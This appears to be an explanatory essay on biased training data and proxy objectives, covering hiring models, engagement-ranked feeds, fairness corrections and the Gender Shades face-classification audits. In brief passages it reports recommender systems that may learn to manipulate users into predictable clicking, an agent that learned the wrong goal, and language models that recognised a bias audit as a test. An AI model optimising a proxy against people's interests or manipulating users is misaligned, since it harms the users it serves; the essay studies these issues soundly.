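# Biased training data and proxy objectives in deployed AI systems

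## What trained systems optimise, and what people want from them

Machine learning is a way of making software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out rules. To build a spam filter, engineers collect many emails that people have already sorted, and a program adjusts its internal numbers until its sorting mostly agrees with theirs. Such software now screens job applications, compares faces with police photographs, scores patients for extra medical care and orders the posts in social media feeds. It can go wrong even when every part works as its builders intended. One possible cause is training data bias, which means that the examples contain systematic errors or differ systematically from the people and cases the system later handles. Another is that the system may optimise a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something that people care about more.

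### From target to deployment

Biased data and proxy objectives usually enter a system before training begins. Suppose a furniture retailer receives 20,000 applications a year for showroom jobs and wants a model to sort them. The retailer's target is to hire people who are good at the job. No database records that directly, so someone has to choose a measurable substitute.

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) gives a typical example of this choice. An employer wants personable sales staff but has no way to measure personableness, so the hiring problem becomes one of predicting sales. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives a similar example, in which banks measure "creditworthiness" by the probability that a borrower misses a payment. During six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team, including a project on car loans, Passi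 and Barocas found that the people involved kept renegotiating what the model should predict, rarely with explicit ethical considerations in mind. The question guided the search for data, but the available data had just as much influence on the question.

Next the retailer collects examples. Each one pairs an old application with a label, the recorded answer that the model will learn to predict. If the proxy is sales, the label is how much that person sold in their first year. Only people the retailer hired have a label, so the examples may not represent everyone who applies.

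Then comes training. Write xᵢ for the i-th application, yᵢ for its label and f(xᵢ) for the model's prediction. Training searches for the version of f that makes this average as small as possible:

(1/n) × [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

Here n is the number of examples and L is a penalty that grows with the gap between prediction and label. Because the formula is an average, large errors on a rare kind of applicant barely change its value. The formula includes y, the recorded value of the proxy, but not the target. Some systems learn by maximising a score instead of minimising an error, but the score is also a proxy.

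The trained model gives each new application a score, and the retailer has to turn these scores into decisions. It can set a threshold, such as interviewing everyone who scores above 0.7, or use a ranking rule, such as interviewing the top fifty each month. Lowering the threshold lets through more unsuitable applicants, which raises the false positive rate (the share of unsuitable applicants whom the model wrongly passes), while raising it turns away more good applicants. Training does not determine which mistake is worse. The retailer then deploys the model to score people who were not in the training data.

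The same chain produces a social media feed. The target might be a feed worth the reader's time. The usual proxy is engagement, which is recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, reposts and viewing time. The labels cost almost nothing because the platform already logs what each user did with each post. The ranking rule puts the posts with the highest predicted engagement at the top. The result is called a ranked feed, as opposed to a chronological feed, which shows posts from the accounts a person follows, newest first.

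### Skewed examples and wrong proxies

Either failure can occur without the other. Suppose the retailer has an excellent proxy but skewed examples. After two years, an experienced manager watches each employee at work and writes a rating, which is exactly what the retailer means by good at the job. But only 60 of the 5,000 past employees trained abroad. The model therefore has almost no data on how a foreign certificate relates to the rating, and its scores for such applicants are close to guesswork.

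Suppose instead that the model is trained to predict first-year sales, from plentiful and accurate records for every kind of applicant. It predicts sales equally well for everyone, but it also selects people for interview who pressure customers into buying sofas they return two weeks later. The data are sound, but first-year sales are the wrong proxy, so the remedy is different too. A thousand more records of employees who trained abroad would probably repair the model that learned from ratings, whereas a million more sales records would only make this one better at finding pushy sellers.

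In real cases, biased data and proxy objectives are harder to separate, because both problems can occur in the label. Developers of crime-prediction models often use arrests as a proxy for crime, and arrests are a racially biased record of who commits it. This is both a poor proxy and a systematic error in the labels. Passi and Barocas point out that such errors are hard to catch because developers normally test a model on examples held back from training. If the labels on those examples came from the same process, the model is marked correct when it reproduces the error. A good test score shows that the model predicts the label, but more testing of this kind cannot show whether the label tracks the target.

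### Revealed, stated and considered preferences

The retailer can at least ask its managers what they are looking for, but a large platform has millions of users, and "what users want" can mean several things.

A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's behaviour. The idea comes from economics, and *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces it to Paul Samuelson's work of 1938. A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. A considered preference is what a person wants after having the relevant facts and enough time to think them over.

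Feeds rely mostly on revealed preference, inferring what users want from what they do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a party guest who stands next to a bowl of potato chips and eats nearly all of them without much thought. A host who infers that the guest loves chips will refill the bowl, while the guest may be hoping that someone takes it away. If the bowl had held salad, the same inference might have been correct. Behaviour is therefore sometimes a good guide to what people want, but behaviour alone does not show when. The host means well, and even a platform that cared only about its users' happiness would make the same mistake if it inferred their happiness from their behaviour.

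In *If We Succeed*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022) gives the example of a chess player who makes a move that leads to certain defeat. A machine that assumed the player was perfectly rational might conclude that the player wanted to lose.

Recommender systems, which pick out a few items for each user from a very large stock, at first predicted users' ratings rather than their behaviour. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* describes how GroupLens, which helped people filter posts on the Usenet discussion boards in the mid-1990s, asked readers to rate posts with a single keystroke and tried to predict those ratings. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), commercial systems have since largely dropped ratings because they were less effective at predicting what users would do. That is a good reason to drop them only if behaviour is the right thing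 to predict.

Asking people what they want does not fully solve the problem, because answers shift with the wording of the question and people do not always report their preferences accurately. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) describes an experiment in which people conveyed their preferences to an AI system more effectively through choices than through written instructions, apparently because they found it hard to put what they wanted into words. Many also failed to recognise which method served them better and handed their decisions to the less accurate AI agent. This is evidence against treating stated preferences as the truth and behaviour as noise. But choosing between options in an experiment is different from pausing over a video late at night, so the result does little to show that clicks reveal what people want.

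No instrument measures considered preferences directly, because they are hypothetical. Vendrov and Nixon, in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describe them as what users would want to do with more information and more time to deliberate. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) propose approximating them by showing users a summary of the past month's recommendations and use, asking them to spend some time thinking about it, and then having them rate how well it matches their goals. The ratings are still stated preferences, though better-informed ones. They cite television as a reason to expect the ratings to differ from viewing figures, since many people report watching more of it than they endorse in retrospect.

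### What an audit can see

An audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs, often carried out by outsiders. The auditors assemble inputs with known right answers, or pairs of inputs that differ in only one way, such as the same job application under two names. They submit the inputs, record the outputs, and compare scores or error rates between groups.

Outsiders can seldom do more than query a system and observe its outputs, because the company holds the code, training data and trained model, and has commercial reasons to keep them private. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send queries and observe outputs. White-box access lets the auditor examine the model's inner workings, including the numbers adjusted during training. Outside-the-box access covers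 documentation, data, deployment details and the developer's own test results. The paper reports that recent audits of the most advanced systems relied mainly on black-box access, and argues that this is too little for a rigorous examination.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an informative audit needs, and takes a more favourable view of it. Such access yields concrete evidence about the particular system, requires no theory of how the model works inside, and lets an auditor query the system repeatedly. The two positions are compatible. Output testing has fairly specific limits for the failures described above. An outside auditor could discover that the retailer's model misjudges applicants who trained abroad, but could not tell from the scores alone whether the cause was too few examples or bad labels. The auditor would need a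 separate measure of the target, such as the rate at which customers return their furniture, to discover that the sales model favours pushy sellers.

### Why researchers call these failures misalignment

Each of the retailer's models reduced the average that its builders trained it to reduce, but the result was still not what the retailer wanted. AI researchers call this misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review for policymakers, applies the word to a system that tends to behave in ways that conflict with people's intentions. Depending on the context, these may be the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole, so the definition leaves open whose intentions count.

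The review describes two routes to misalignment, which are similar to the two failures in the hiring case. In goal misspecification, the goal people give the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they intended. In goal misgeneralisation, the model draws the wrong general lesson from its training data. Researchers demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in a simple video game by training an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place, then moving the coin. The agent ignored the coin and went to the old spot. Getting the coin and going to that spot had required the same behaviour in training, so the agent's success there didn't show which one it had learned.

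Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses "misalignment" more narrowly, only for cases in which a system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, and acknowledges that people also use the term for other cases. Under this definition, a feed that maximises clicks because its developer wanted clicks would not be misaligned.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the term "AI alignment" has changed. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (Jha, Svarc and Bagiński, 2026) dates the term to about 2016, when it belonged to research on highly advanced future systems. It has since acquired at least three meanings: that a system reliably does the task its users set, that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that it does not pursue goals of its own that could end in a takeover. Skewed training data (the paper's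 example is Gender Shades, a 2018 study of face analysis) and click-maximising feeds both fall under the second meaning. Jha and colleagues warn that the shared term hides real conflicts. Work that makes a chatbot state fewer falsehoods reduces a present harm, but it also makes the system more competent, which someone worried about takeover may object to.

The distinction between harms from incompetence and harms from misdirected competence is also useful for present-day systems. A model that guesses about applicants who trained abroad does part of its job badly. A feed that predicts clicks very well is optimised for the wrong goal, so predicting them even better need not help.

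*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a small mathematical example of how optimising a proxy can reduce true value. The true value of a feed is the sum of its advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). Attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² cannot exceed 100. The best available feed sets each quantity to 5, for a total of 20. Because diversity and well-being are hard to measure, the designers tell the system to maximise only A + B. If no quantity can fall below zero, the optimum for that proxy sets A and B to about 7.1 each and C and D to zero, for a true total of about 14. As the system optimises the proxy, true value rises at first, then levels off and falls, so early results can look like success. The numbers are illustrative, and no one has measured a real feed in these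 units. The example shows that this loss can occur without a bug or bad intent when a system keeps optimising an incomplete objective.

Recommender systems became a standard example in writing on alignment from about 2019, when Vendrov and Nixon's post and Russell's book *Human Compatible* appeared. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell called content recommendation perhaps the clearest demonstration of the gap between what people can specify and what they want. Stray and colleagues named this the "recommender alignment problem" and identified clickbait as one of its earliest recognised cases, in which systems that optimised for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles regardless of the content. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) applies the term in its title to feeds that perform as designed but optimise signals that diverge from what people value.

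Recommender systems are an appealing example of proxy objectives in use because they are real, enormous and explicitly built to optimise a number. Some claims about them are much stronger than the point about proxies. In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell argues that content-selection algorithms learn to manipulate users into clicking more predictably, which Russell thinks may contribute to polarisation and extremism. These claims need their own evidence, because a mismatch between clicks and preferences does not establish them. Vendrov and Nixon originally listed radicalisation and damage to relationships among the side effects of recommenders. In October 2021 they added a note to their post, conceding that the evidence for concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative" and saying that their main argument did not strongly depend on it.

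## How skewed training data produces unequal errors

Training minimises the average error across all examples, so each group influences the model in proportion to its size. This alone can make the model perform worse for a small group, even when every example is accurate and nobody intended a difference.

### Why the average favours the larger group

Divide the people in the training data into K groups. Write α for a group's share of the examples and e for the model's error rate on that group. Then

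total error = α₁e₁ + α₂e₂ + … + α_K e_K

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) uses a formula of this kind to explain why speech recognisers can be very accurate overall and still do badly on minority accents, a pattern it calls representation disparity.

Suppose one group supplies 90% of the training examples and another supplies 10%. Cutting the large group's error by one percentage point lowers the total error by 0.9 points, so it offsets a rise of nine points in the small group's error. For example, a model that errs on 6% of both groups has a total error of 6%. A model that errs on 4% of the large group and 20% of the small one has a total error of 3.6 + 2.0 = 5.6%. Training favors the second model, although the small group's error is more than three times as high. The two models would tie if that error reached 24%. For the furniture retailer,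 where 60 of 5,000 employees trained abroad, the ratio is about 82 to one instead of nine to one.

This trade-off arises only when one model cannot serve both groups equally well. If the same pattern holds for everyone, or the model is flexible enough to learn a separate pattern for each group, improving the fit for one group need not worsen it for the other. Hashimoto and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which the right answer is 1 for one group and −1 for the other, but the model can give only a single number. If the penalty is the distance from the right answer, the model will give the majority group's answer, however small the majority.

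The gap in error rates between groups can also grow as a model is retrained. In a simulation, Hashimoto and colleagues started with two groups of 1,000 users and a model that was about equally accurate for both. Users left in proportion to the errors they experienced, and each round the model was retrained on those who stayed. Chance fluctuations made one group slightly smaller, the model then fitted that group slightly worse, and after 500 rounds almost none of its members remained. This pattern is more plausible for a dictation app, which people can stop using, than for screening software that job applicants never chose.

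### Four kinds of skew

The simplest kind is too few examples of a group, as with the retailer's foreign-trained employees.

A group can also have plenty of training examples that are of poorer quality than other groups'. If the retailer ran every foreign CV through bad translation software, half the job titles might be wrong. The model would learn less from those CVs, and counting them would not reveal the problem.

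Labels can record past discrimination. If managers gave women lower ratings for the same work, a model trained to predict the ratings will predict lower ones for women. (A label can also measure the wrong thing for everyone, as when health costs stand in for medical need.)

Finally, text and images carry stereotyped associations, which a model can absorb without anyone labelling anything.

Amazon's abandoned hiring tool is a famous example of skewed data, but it is hard to say which kind of skew it shows. The account comes from a Reuters report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), which relied on five people familiar with the project. From 2014, a team at Amazon built 500 models for different jobs and locations, which together rated applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015,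 the company had realised that the scores for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' CVs.

Dastin does not report what label the models learned to predict. If they were trained to predict past hiring decisions, they may have learned the recruiters' preferences. If they learned what a typical past applicant looked like, the scarcity of women could have been enough to make the word "women's" count against a candidate. Amazon edited the models to ignore the offending terms, but this did not guarantee that they would not sort candidates in other ways that disadvantaged women. The tool also often recommended unqualified people almost at random. Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Dastin's sources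 said recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone, while Amazon said its recruiters never used it to evaluate candidates.

Biased labels are easier to recognise when the label is openly a matter of opinion. CelebA, a collection of 202,599 celebrity photographs often used to train and test face-analysis software, has 40 yes-or-no tags for each photograph, including "Attractive". In *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA*, Park and He (2026) sorted the other 39 tags into seven bundles that tend to occur together, and compared how often women and men in each bundle were tagged "Attractive". (CelebA's annotators had judged sex from appearance.) In the bundle built around youth, make-up and smiling, the share was about 75% for women and 28% for men. In the bundle built around grey hair, facial hair, body size and neckties, it was 6% for women and 10% for men.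 Annotators called women attractive more often overall, but departing from the youthful look lowered the share much more for women than for men.

Park and He then trained a model on the tags, and it predicted "Attractive" correctly for 79% of the images held back from training. In separate models for each sex, smiling and lipstick generally raised the predicted score for women and lowered it for men. A more accurate model would reproduce the annotators' standards more closely. Few women fall into the grey-hair-and-neckties bundle, and photographs in the same bundle differ in other ways, so the audit does not prove that the annotators would have judged otherwise identical faces differently.

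### Associations in text and images

Word2vec, a program that Google researchers released in 2013, shows how a model can learn stereotypes from unlabeled text. It represents each word as a list of numbers and adjusts the lists until words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. Subtracting one word's list from another's gives a rough measure of how the two words differ, so the program can search for pairs that differ in the way "she" differs from "he".

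In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), human raters judged whether word pairs were biased or appropriate. Ten called the pair midwife and doctor biased, and one called it appropriate. Nine called registered nurse and physician biased, and one called it appropriate. The paper also tested a correction that removes the gender component from words that are not gendered by definition. The correction helped, but eight raters still called one of the remaining pairs, hostess and bartender, biased.

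Age allows a firmer test than such pairs, which could merely reflect who does which job, because age associations can be checked against official statistics. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, analysed nearly 1.4 million online images and videos. The US census shows no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce, but the images and videos showed women as younger across occupations and social roles. Nine language models trained on internet text had the same association.

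Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 CVs for 54 occupations, under male and female names matched for popularity and ethnicity. The CVs for women's names described people who were 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience than those for men's names. When ChatGPT scored the CVs, it rated older men highest, but it rated young women above young men. The researchers could not trace this distortion to particular training documents, but they found the same distortion in internet text, as one would expect if the model had learned it from that text.

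In image generators, the associations appear when the user leaves details of the picture unspecified. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 as available in late January 2026. The prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a human being", "a person", "an individual" or "someone". Each model generated 400 images per prompt, for a total of 3,200, and face-analysis software estimated the gender and race of the person shown.

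| Share of images that the software classified as | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, all prompts | 93.7% | 29.4% |
| Women, "a human being" | 86.5% | 0.8% |
| Women, "someone" | 99.5% | 72.5% |
| White, all prompts | 95.9% | 96.9% |
| Black, all prompts | 0% | 2.4% |
| Asian, all prompts | 0% | 0.4% |

The two companies' models had opposite gender defaults, which is hard to explain if every model copies the same male-dominated internet. The companies used different data and different methods of adjusting their models, and testing only the outputs cannot show which of these produced the opposite defaults. GPT's default was also fragile, since changing "a human being" to "someone" turned a nearly all-male set of pictures into a mostly female one.

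The race figures skew in the same direction for both models, but they depend on software that can make mistakes. Balestri also measured skin colour directly and found that nearly 90% of GPT's faces fell into the two lightest of six skin types, while Gemini's spread further into the middle of the scale. Some of Gemini's images may therefore be more varied than the label "white" suggests, though blusher on the women's faces also affected the measurements.

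### Language models that screen and rank CVs

Employers can now give CVs to general-purpose language models, which learned from text full of such associations. If the models simply reproduced them, they should favour the same applicants as biased human recruiters do. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models on 24,024 pairs of applications for real job postings, identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. The models had to answer yes or no to a phone interview. GPT-3.5, an older model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for applicants with white names, a somewhat larger gap than the 1.6 points that a field experiment had found among human recruiters at 108 large US companies.

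Of the 13 models released since then, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later adjustments to model behaviour first overshot and then moved towards neutrality. The results fit that explanation but are not a test of it, and only one of the models dates from 2023.

Employers may also want candidates ranked, which could reveal biases that one-at-a-time decisions miss. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested this with 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They combined twelve profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage with 40 names chosen to signal race and gender. The models rated single profiles, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked groups of four.

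Ranking identical CVs under different names did not work as a test of bias because the models tied them every time, as the instructions allowed. When the models were asked the purpose of such a request, their responses usually described it as a test of bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore built disguised groups of candidates who differed in quality, and rotated the names so that names associated with each race appeared equally often at every quality level and list position.

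None of the 36 planned comparisons, which covered three fields, four demographic groups and three kinds of question, showed a difference that survived correction for the number of tests. A follow-up with 12,000 more places in the hiring rankings found a gap of 0.008 of a rank between Black and white names, and a penalty larger than about 0.05 of a rank is unlikely. Being listed first improved a CV's position by 0.11 of a rank, so the order in which an employer enters the CVs may matter more than the names on them. The evidence is strong for ranking by these five models, but it has limits. The hiring test used only twelve underlying CVs, names were the only demographic signal, and the lending and triage rankings were too imprecise to rule out a penalty of similar size.

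In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five mostly older models estimate salaries for 2,484 CVs, each in twelve versions. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%, whether it acted as a regular recruiter or a senior expert. But the CVs also described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". On 300 CVs with identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as the recruiter, but in only one of four acting as the expert. Part of the original gap therefore came from the adjectives.

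*Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) examined nearly a million CV summaries written by four models. When the candidate's name changed, the facts stayed largely stable, but the evaluative wording varied subtly, mostly at the extremes. In a simulated hiring process, this variation made decisions less stable in both directions. An audit that compares only group averages could miss this, because unearned gains and losses cancel out.

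### What the main corrections can fix

Collecting more data helps most when the problem is missing examples. *Fairness Without Labels* (Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) started with a model that predicts gender from faces. Its 47,000 training images were almost evenly split between women and men, but balance by gender alone was not enough. On a test set of mostly East Asian faces, the model was right for 97.9% of the men and only 48.6% of the women. Further training on FairFace, a collection balanced across seven racial groups, raised accuracy for women to 79.7% and lowered it for men to 95.4%. Another round of training, on images that included the collection the test set came from, brought both to 96.2%. Some of that last gain may come from matching the test set's style of photograph.

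Developers need to know which groups are missing before they can collect the right examples. For large image collections, they usually have to use software to guess each person's group. *Fairness is in the details* (Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes, 2025) presents a statistical test that compares a face dataset's make-up with reference shares, such as those of the world population, and accounts for the software's mistakes.

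Engineers who cannot get new examples from the small group can reweight the existing ones so that they count for more. In the 90/10 case, multiplying each of the small group's errors by nine makes one point of error count the same for either group. But reweighting adds no information. If the retailer gave each of its 60 foreign-trained employees the weight of 82 people, the model might memorise their quirks. *Just Train Twice* describes a variant for training data that doesn't record group membership. Engineers train a model, give extra weight to the examples it gets wrong, and train again. Mislabelled examples will often get extra weight too.

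A related method equalises the groups' shares by choosing which examples to include. Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) built a face dataset this way in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. A model trained on it correctly identified 72.1% of Black women as women, against 65.0% and 55.0% for models trained on two older datasets. But it correctly identified only 73.5% of Black men, against 75.8% and 92.5% for the older models, so the gap between Black women and Black men narrowed partly because accuracy for the men fell. Each model was tested on images from its own dataset, so the comparison is rough.

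Balancing the training data can also reduce accuracy. In another experiment, Dong and colleagues had their model label new faces, then retrained it on equal numbers of faces it had labeled as women and men. Compared with retraining without balancing, this raised accuracy for women from 54.1% to 77.3% when the new faces were diverse. When they were all of East Asian women, every face selected as a man's was a misclassified woman's, and balancing lowered accuracy for women from 74.6% to 44.1%.

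Group distributionally robust optimisation, described in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026), trains a model to minimise the largest of the group error rates e₁, e₂, …, e_K instead of the average error. It would choose the model that errs on 6% of both groups over the one that errs on 4% of one and 20% of the other. A version by Hashimoto and colleagues does not need to know who belongs to which group, only a lower limit on the smallest group's share. It gives more weight to examples with large errors, and it improved minority users' satisfaction in a test of text autocomplete. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) applies the idea to training language models, grouping problems by difficulty rather than by demographic group so that frequent or easy ones do not dominate.

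Worst-group training goes wrong when one group's labels are much noisier than the rest, as *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) explains. Suppose a fifth of a small group's yes-or-no labels are wrong at random. Even a perfect model would appear to err on 20% of that group. Reducing a larger group's error below 20% would not improve the training objective, because the small group would still have the highest error.

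Setting a separate threshold for each group changes how scores become decisions without changing the model. Suppose a cut-off of 0.7 passes 80% of the retailer's good local applicants but only 50% of the good applicants who trained abroad, because the model consistently scores them too low. A cut-off of 0.6 for that group might close the gap. But if the model's scores don't separate good applicants from unsuitable ones in that group, the lower cut-off will also let through many more unsuitable people. The retailer must also know each applicant's group, information many online services don't have about their users, and be willing to treat two people with the same score differently.

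None of these methods repairs a biased label. Suppose half of the retailer's foreign-trained employees are good at the job, but managers rated a fifth of those good workers as poor. Only 40% will then be recorded as good. An estimate from 100 such records would typically be within about 5 points of 40%, and one from 10,000 records within about half a point, so more data makes the estimate more precise but still leaves it centred 10 points too low. Reweighting and worst-group training would push the model to fit the same ratings more closely, and thresholds chosen to equalise errors would equalise how often the model disagrees with the managers' ratings. The retailer needs different labels, perhaps new ratings from people who do not know where each employee trained.

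## Audits of gender classification and of police face searches

Auditors can measure unequal errors in face software unusually directly, because they can test it on photographs of people whose details are already known. They have tested gender classification, in which software labels a photograph "male" or "female", and identification, in which software searches a database to find out who someone is. The best-known audit concerns gender classification, but a mistake in identification can be much more serious because it can make an innocent person a suspect.

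### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ were selling to software developers in spring 2017. Existing sets of test photographs were a poor basis for comparing groups because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a set of 500 public figures that the US government released in 2015, and 86.2% of Adience, another common set.

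The researchers therefore built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women members, and the African and Nordic countries lie near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were also easy to classify because the sitters mostly face the camera in reasonable light, so everyday snapshots would probably produce more errors.

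Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, labelled the portraits, and a dermatologist decided the final skin types. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type I (lightest) to type VI (darkest). Dermatologists use it to judge skin cancer risk. Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as lighter and IV to VI as darker, partly because a label based on a photograph can easily be off by one type. They preferred skin type to race because skin colour varies widely within a racial category and the categories differ between countries.

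| Share misclassified | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

All three classifiers did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. IBM's classifier was wrong about roughly 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women and one of the 385 lighter-skinned men. Customers could not have seen this difference from its overall accuracy of 88%.

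### What "error rate" means here

In the paper's tables, the error rate is one minus the positive predictive value. For women, positive predictive value is the share of faces labelled "female" that are women's. This can differ greatly from the share of women whom the software labels correctly.

The printed error rates match the share of each group misclassified, not the paper's definition. Microsoft's are 10.7% for women and 2.6% for men. The set contains about 566 women and 704 men, so on this reading the classifier misclassified 61 women as men and 18 men as women. Of the roughly 523 faces it labelled "female", 505, or 96.5%, were women's. That share is the positive predictive value, but the table prints 96.5% as the true positive rate for women, the share of women labelled correctly. The names of these two rows appear to be swapped.

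The 2018 follow-up audit defines a group's error as the percentage of its faces that the software misclassified, excluding faces the software failed to detect. The figures from the two years can therefore be compared, even though their stated definitions differ.

### The same classifier on an older test set

Because the figures are shares of each group, they also show how much a headline error rate depends on who is in the test. IJB-A was 4.4% darker-skinned women, 16.0% darker-skinned men, 20.2% lighter-skinned women and 59.4% lighter-skinned men. With IBM's four error rates, that mix gives an overall error of

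0.044 × 34.7 + 0.160 × 12.0 + 0.202 × 7.1 + 0.594 × 0.3 ≈ 5.1%

On the parliamentary portraits, the same four error rates average 12.1%. A company testing on the older mix would see less than half the error without having improved anything. (This isolates the effect of the mix. IJB-A's photographs are less controlled than official portraits, so the real error on them could well be higher.)

### Could the photographs explain the gap?

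European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits than African ones, with less variation in pose. Nearly all the darker-skinned people in the set were members of African parliaments, so the effect of poorer photographs could have looked like an effect of skin colour.

Buolamwini and Gebru checked this by analyzing the South African portraits alone. These 437 portraits were sharp and consistent, and covered the widest range of skin types of any of the six parliaments. The pattern remained. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. Face++ misclassified 36.0% of darker-skinned women, 0.5% of darker-skinned men and no lighter-skinned people. IBM's error rates were 33.1% for darker-skinned women, 5.7% for darker-skinned men, 1.6% for lighter-skinned men and zero for lighter-skinned women.

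The subset contains only about 27 lighter-skinned women, so even with zero errors observed, the true error rate for them could be as high as about one in ten. That would still be far below the rates for darker-skinned women. The check makes it unlikely that differences between the countries' photographs explain the gap. Camera settings could still contribute, because they often expose light skin better than dark skin, even in the same room.

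### The re-audit of August 2018

In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) ran the same portraits through the three companies' updated products and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named. The three original companies had received the first audit's results in December 2017, about two months before the public release. IBM released a new version within 66 days, Microsoft within 189 and Face++ within 190.

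Between May 2017 and August 2018, the gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points for Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM. Overall error also fell, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by doing worse on lighter-skinned men. Both audits used the same portraits, and Microsoft's new classifier got nearly all of them right, so camera exposure cannot have made accurate classification impossible.

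Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Raji and Buolamwini took the contrast with companies that had been publicly named as evidence that naming a company leads it to improve its classifier. That is plausible, but nobody had tested earlier versions of Amazon's or Kairos's classifiers on these portraits, so their rate of improvement is unknown.

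### Disputes over the results

Neither audit could establish the cause of the errors, because the companies did not disclose their training data. As the previous section explained, systems tend to make more errors on groups with few training examples. The test sets of the time were skewed, so the training sets probably were too. Earlier research had also found that face recognition systems from Western and Asian developers each did better on faces from their own region, and IBM said that AI systems are "only as effective as the data they're trained on". All of this suggests that the training data was a cause, but outsiders could not tell how much of the improvement came from new photographs and how much from new training methods.

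Face++ misclassified only 0.7% of darker-skinned men but 6.0% of lighter-skinned women, so dark skin alone was not enough to cause errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that skin colour may be correlated with face shapes, or with ways of presenting as a woman or a man, that were rare in the training data.

The classification threshold could also be part of the explanation. Among darker-skinned people, Face++ misclassified about 93 women as men but only two men as women. A different threshold might have made the classifier fairer, though with more errors on men. However, the companies chose the threshold, and customers could not change it.

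The companies may also have improved their results on these 1,270 portraits without fixing the underlying weakness. The researchers had not given the portraits to any company before the re-audit, but their paper described the set in enough detail for IBM to build a replica. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its replica, whereas the re-audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, which leaves out many of the hard cases. A better check would have tested the new versions on fresh photographs and counted every answer.

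In early 2019 Amazon objected that the researchers had not used its current software, and that a test of gender classification could not show how accurately its product identified people. Amazon was right about identification, which is why identification needs separate tests. But that does not excuse the errors of the gender classifier, which Amazon was also selling. In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice in the United States, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police.

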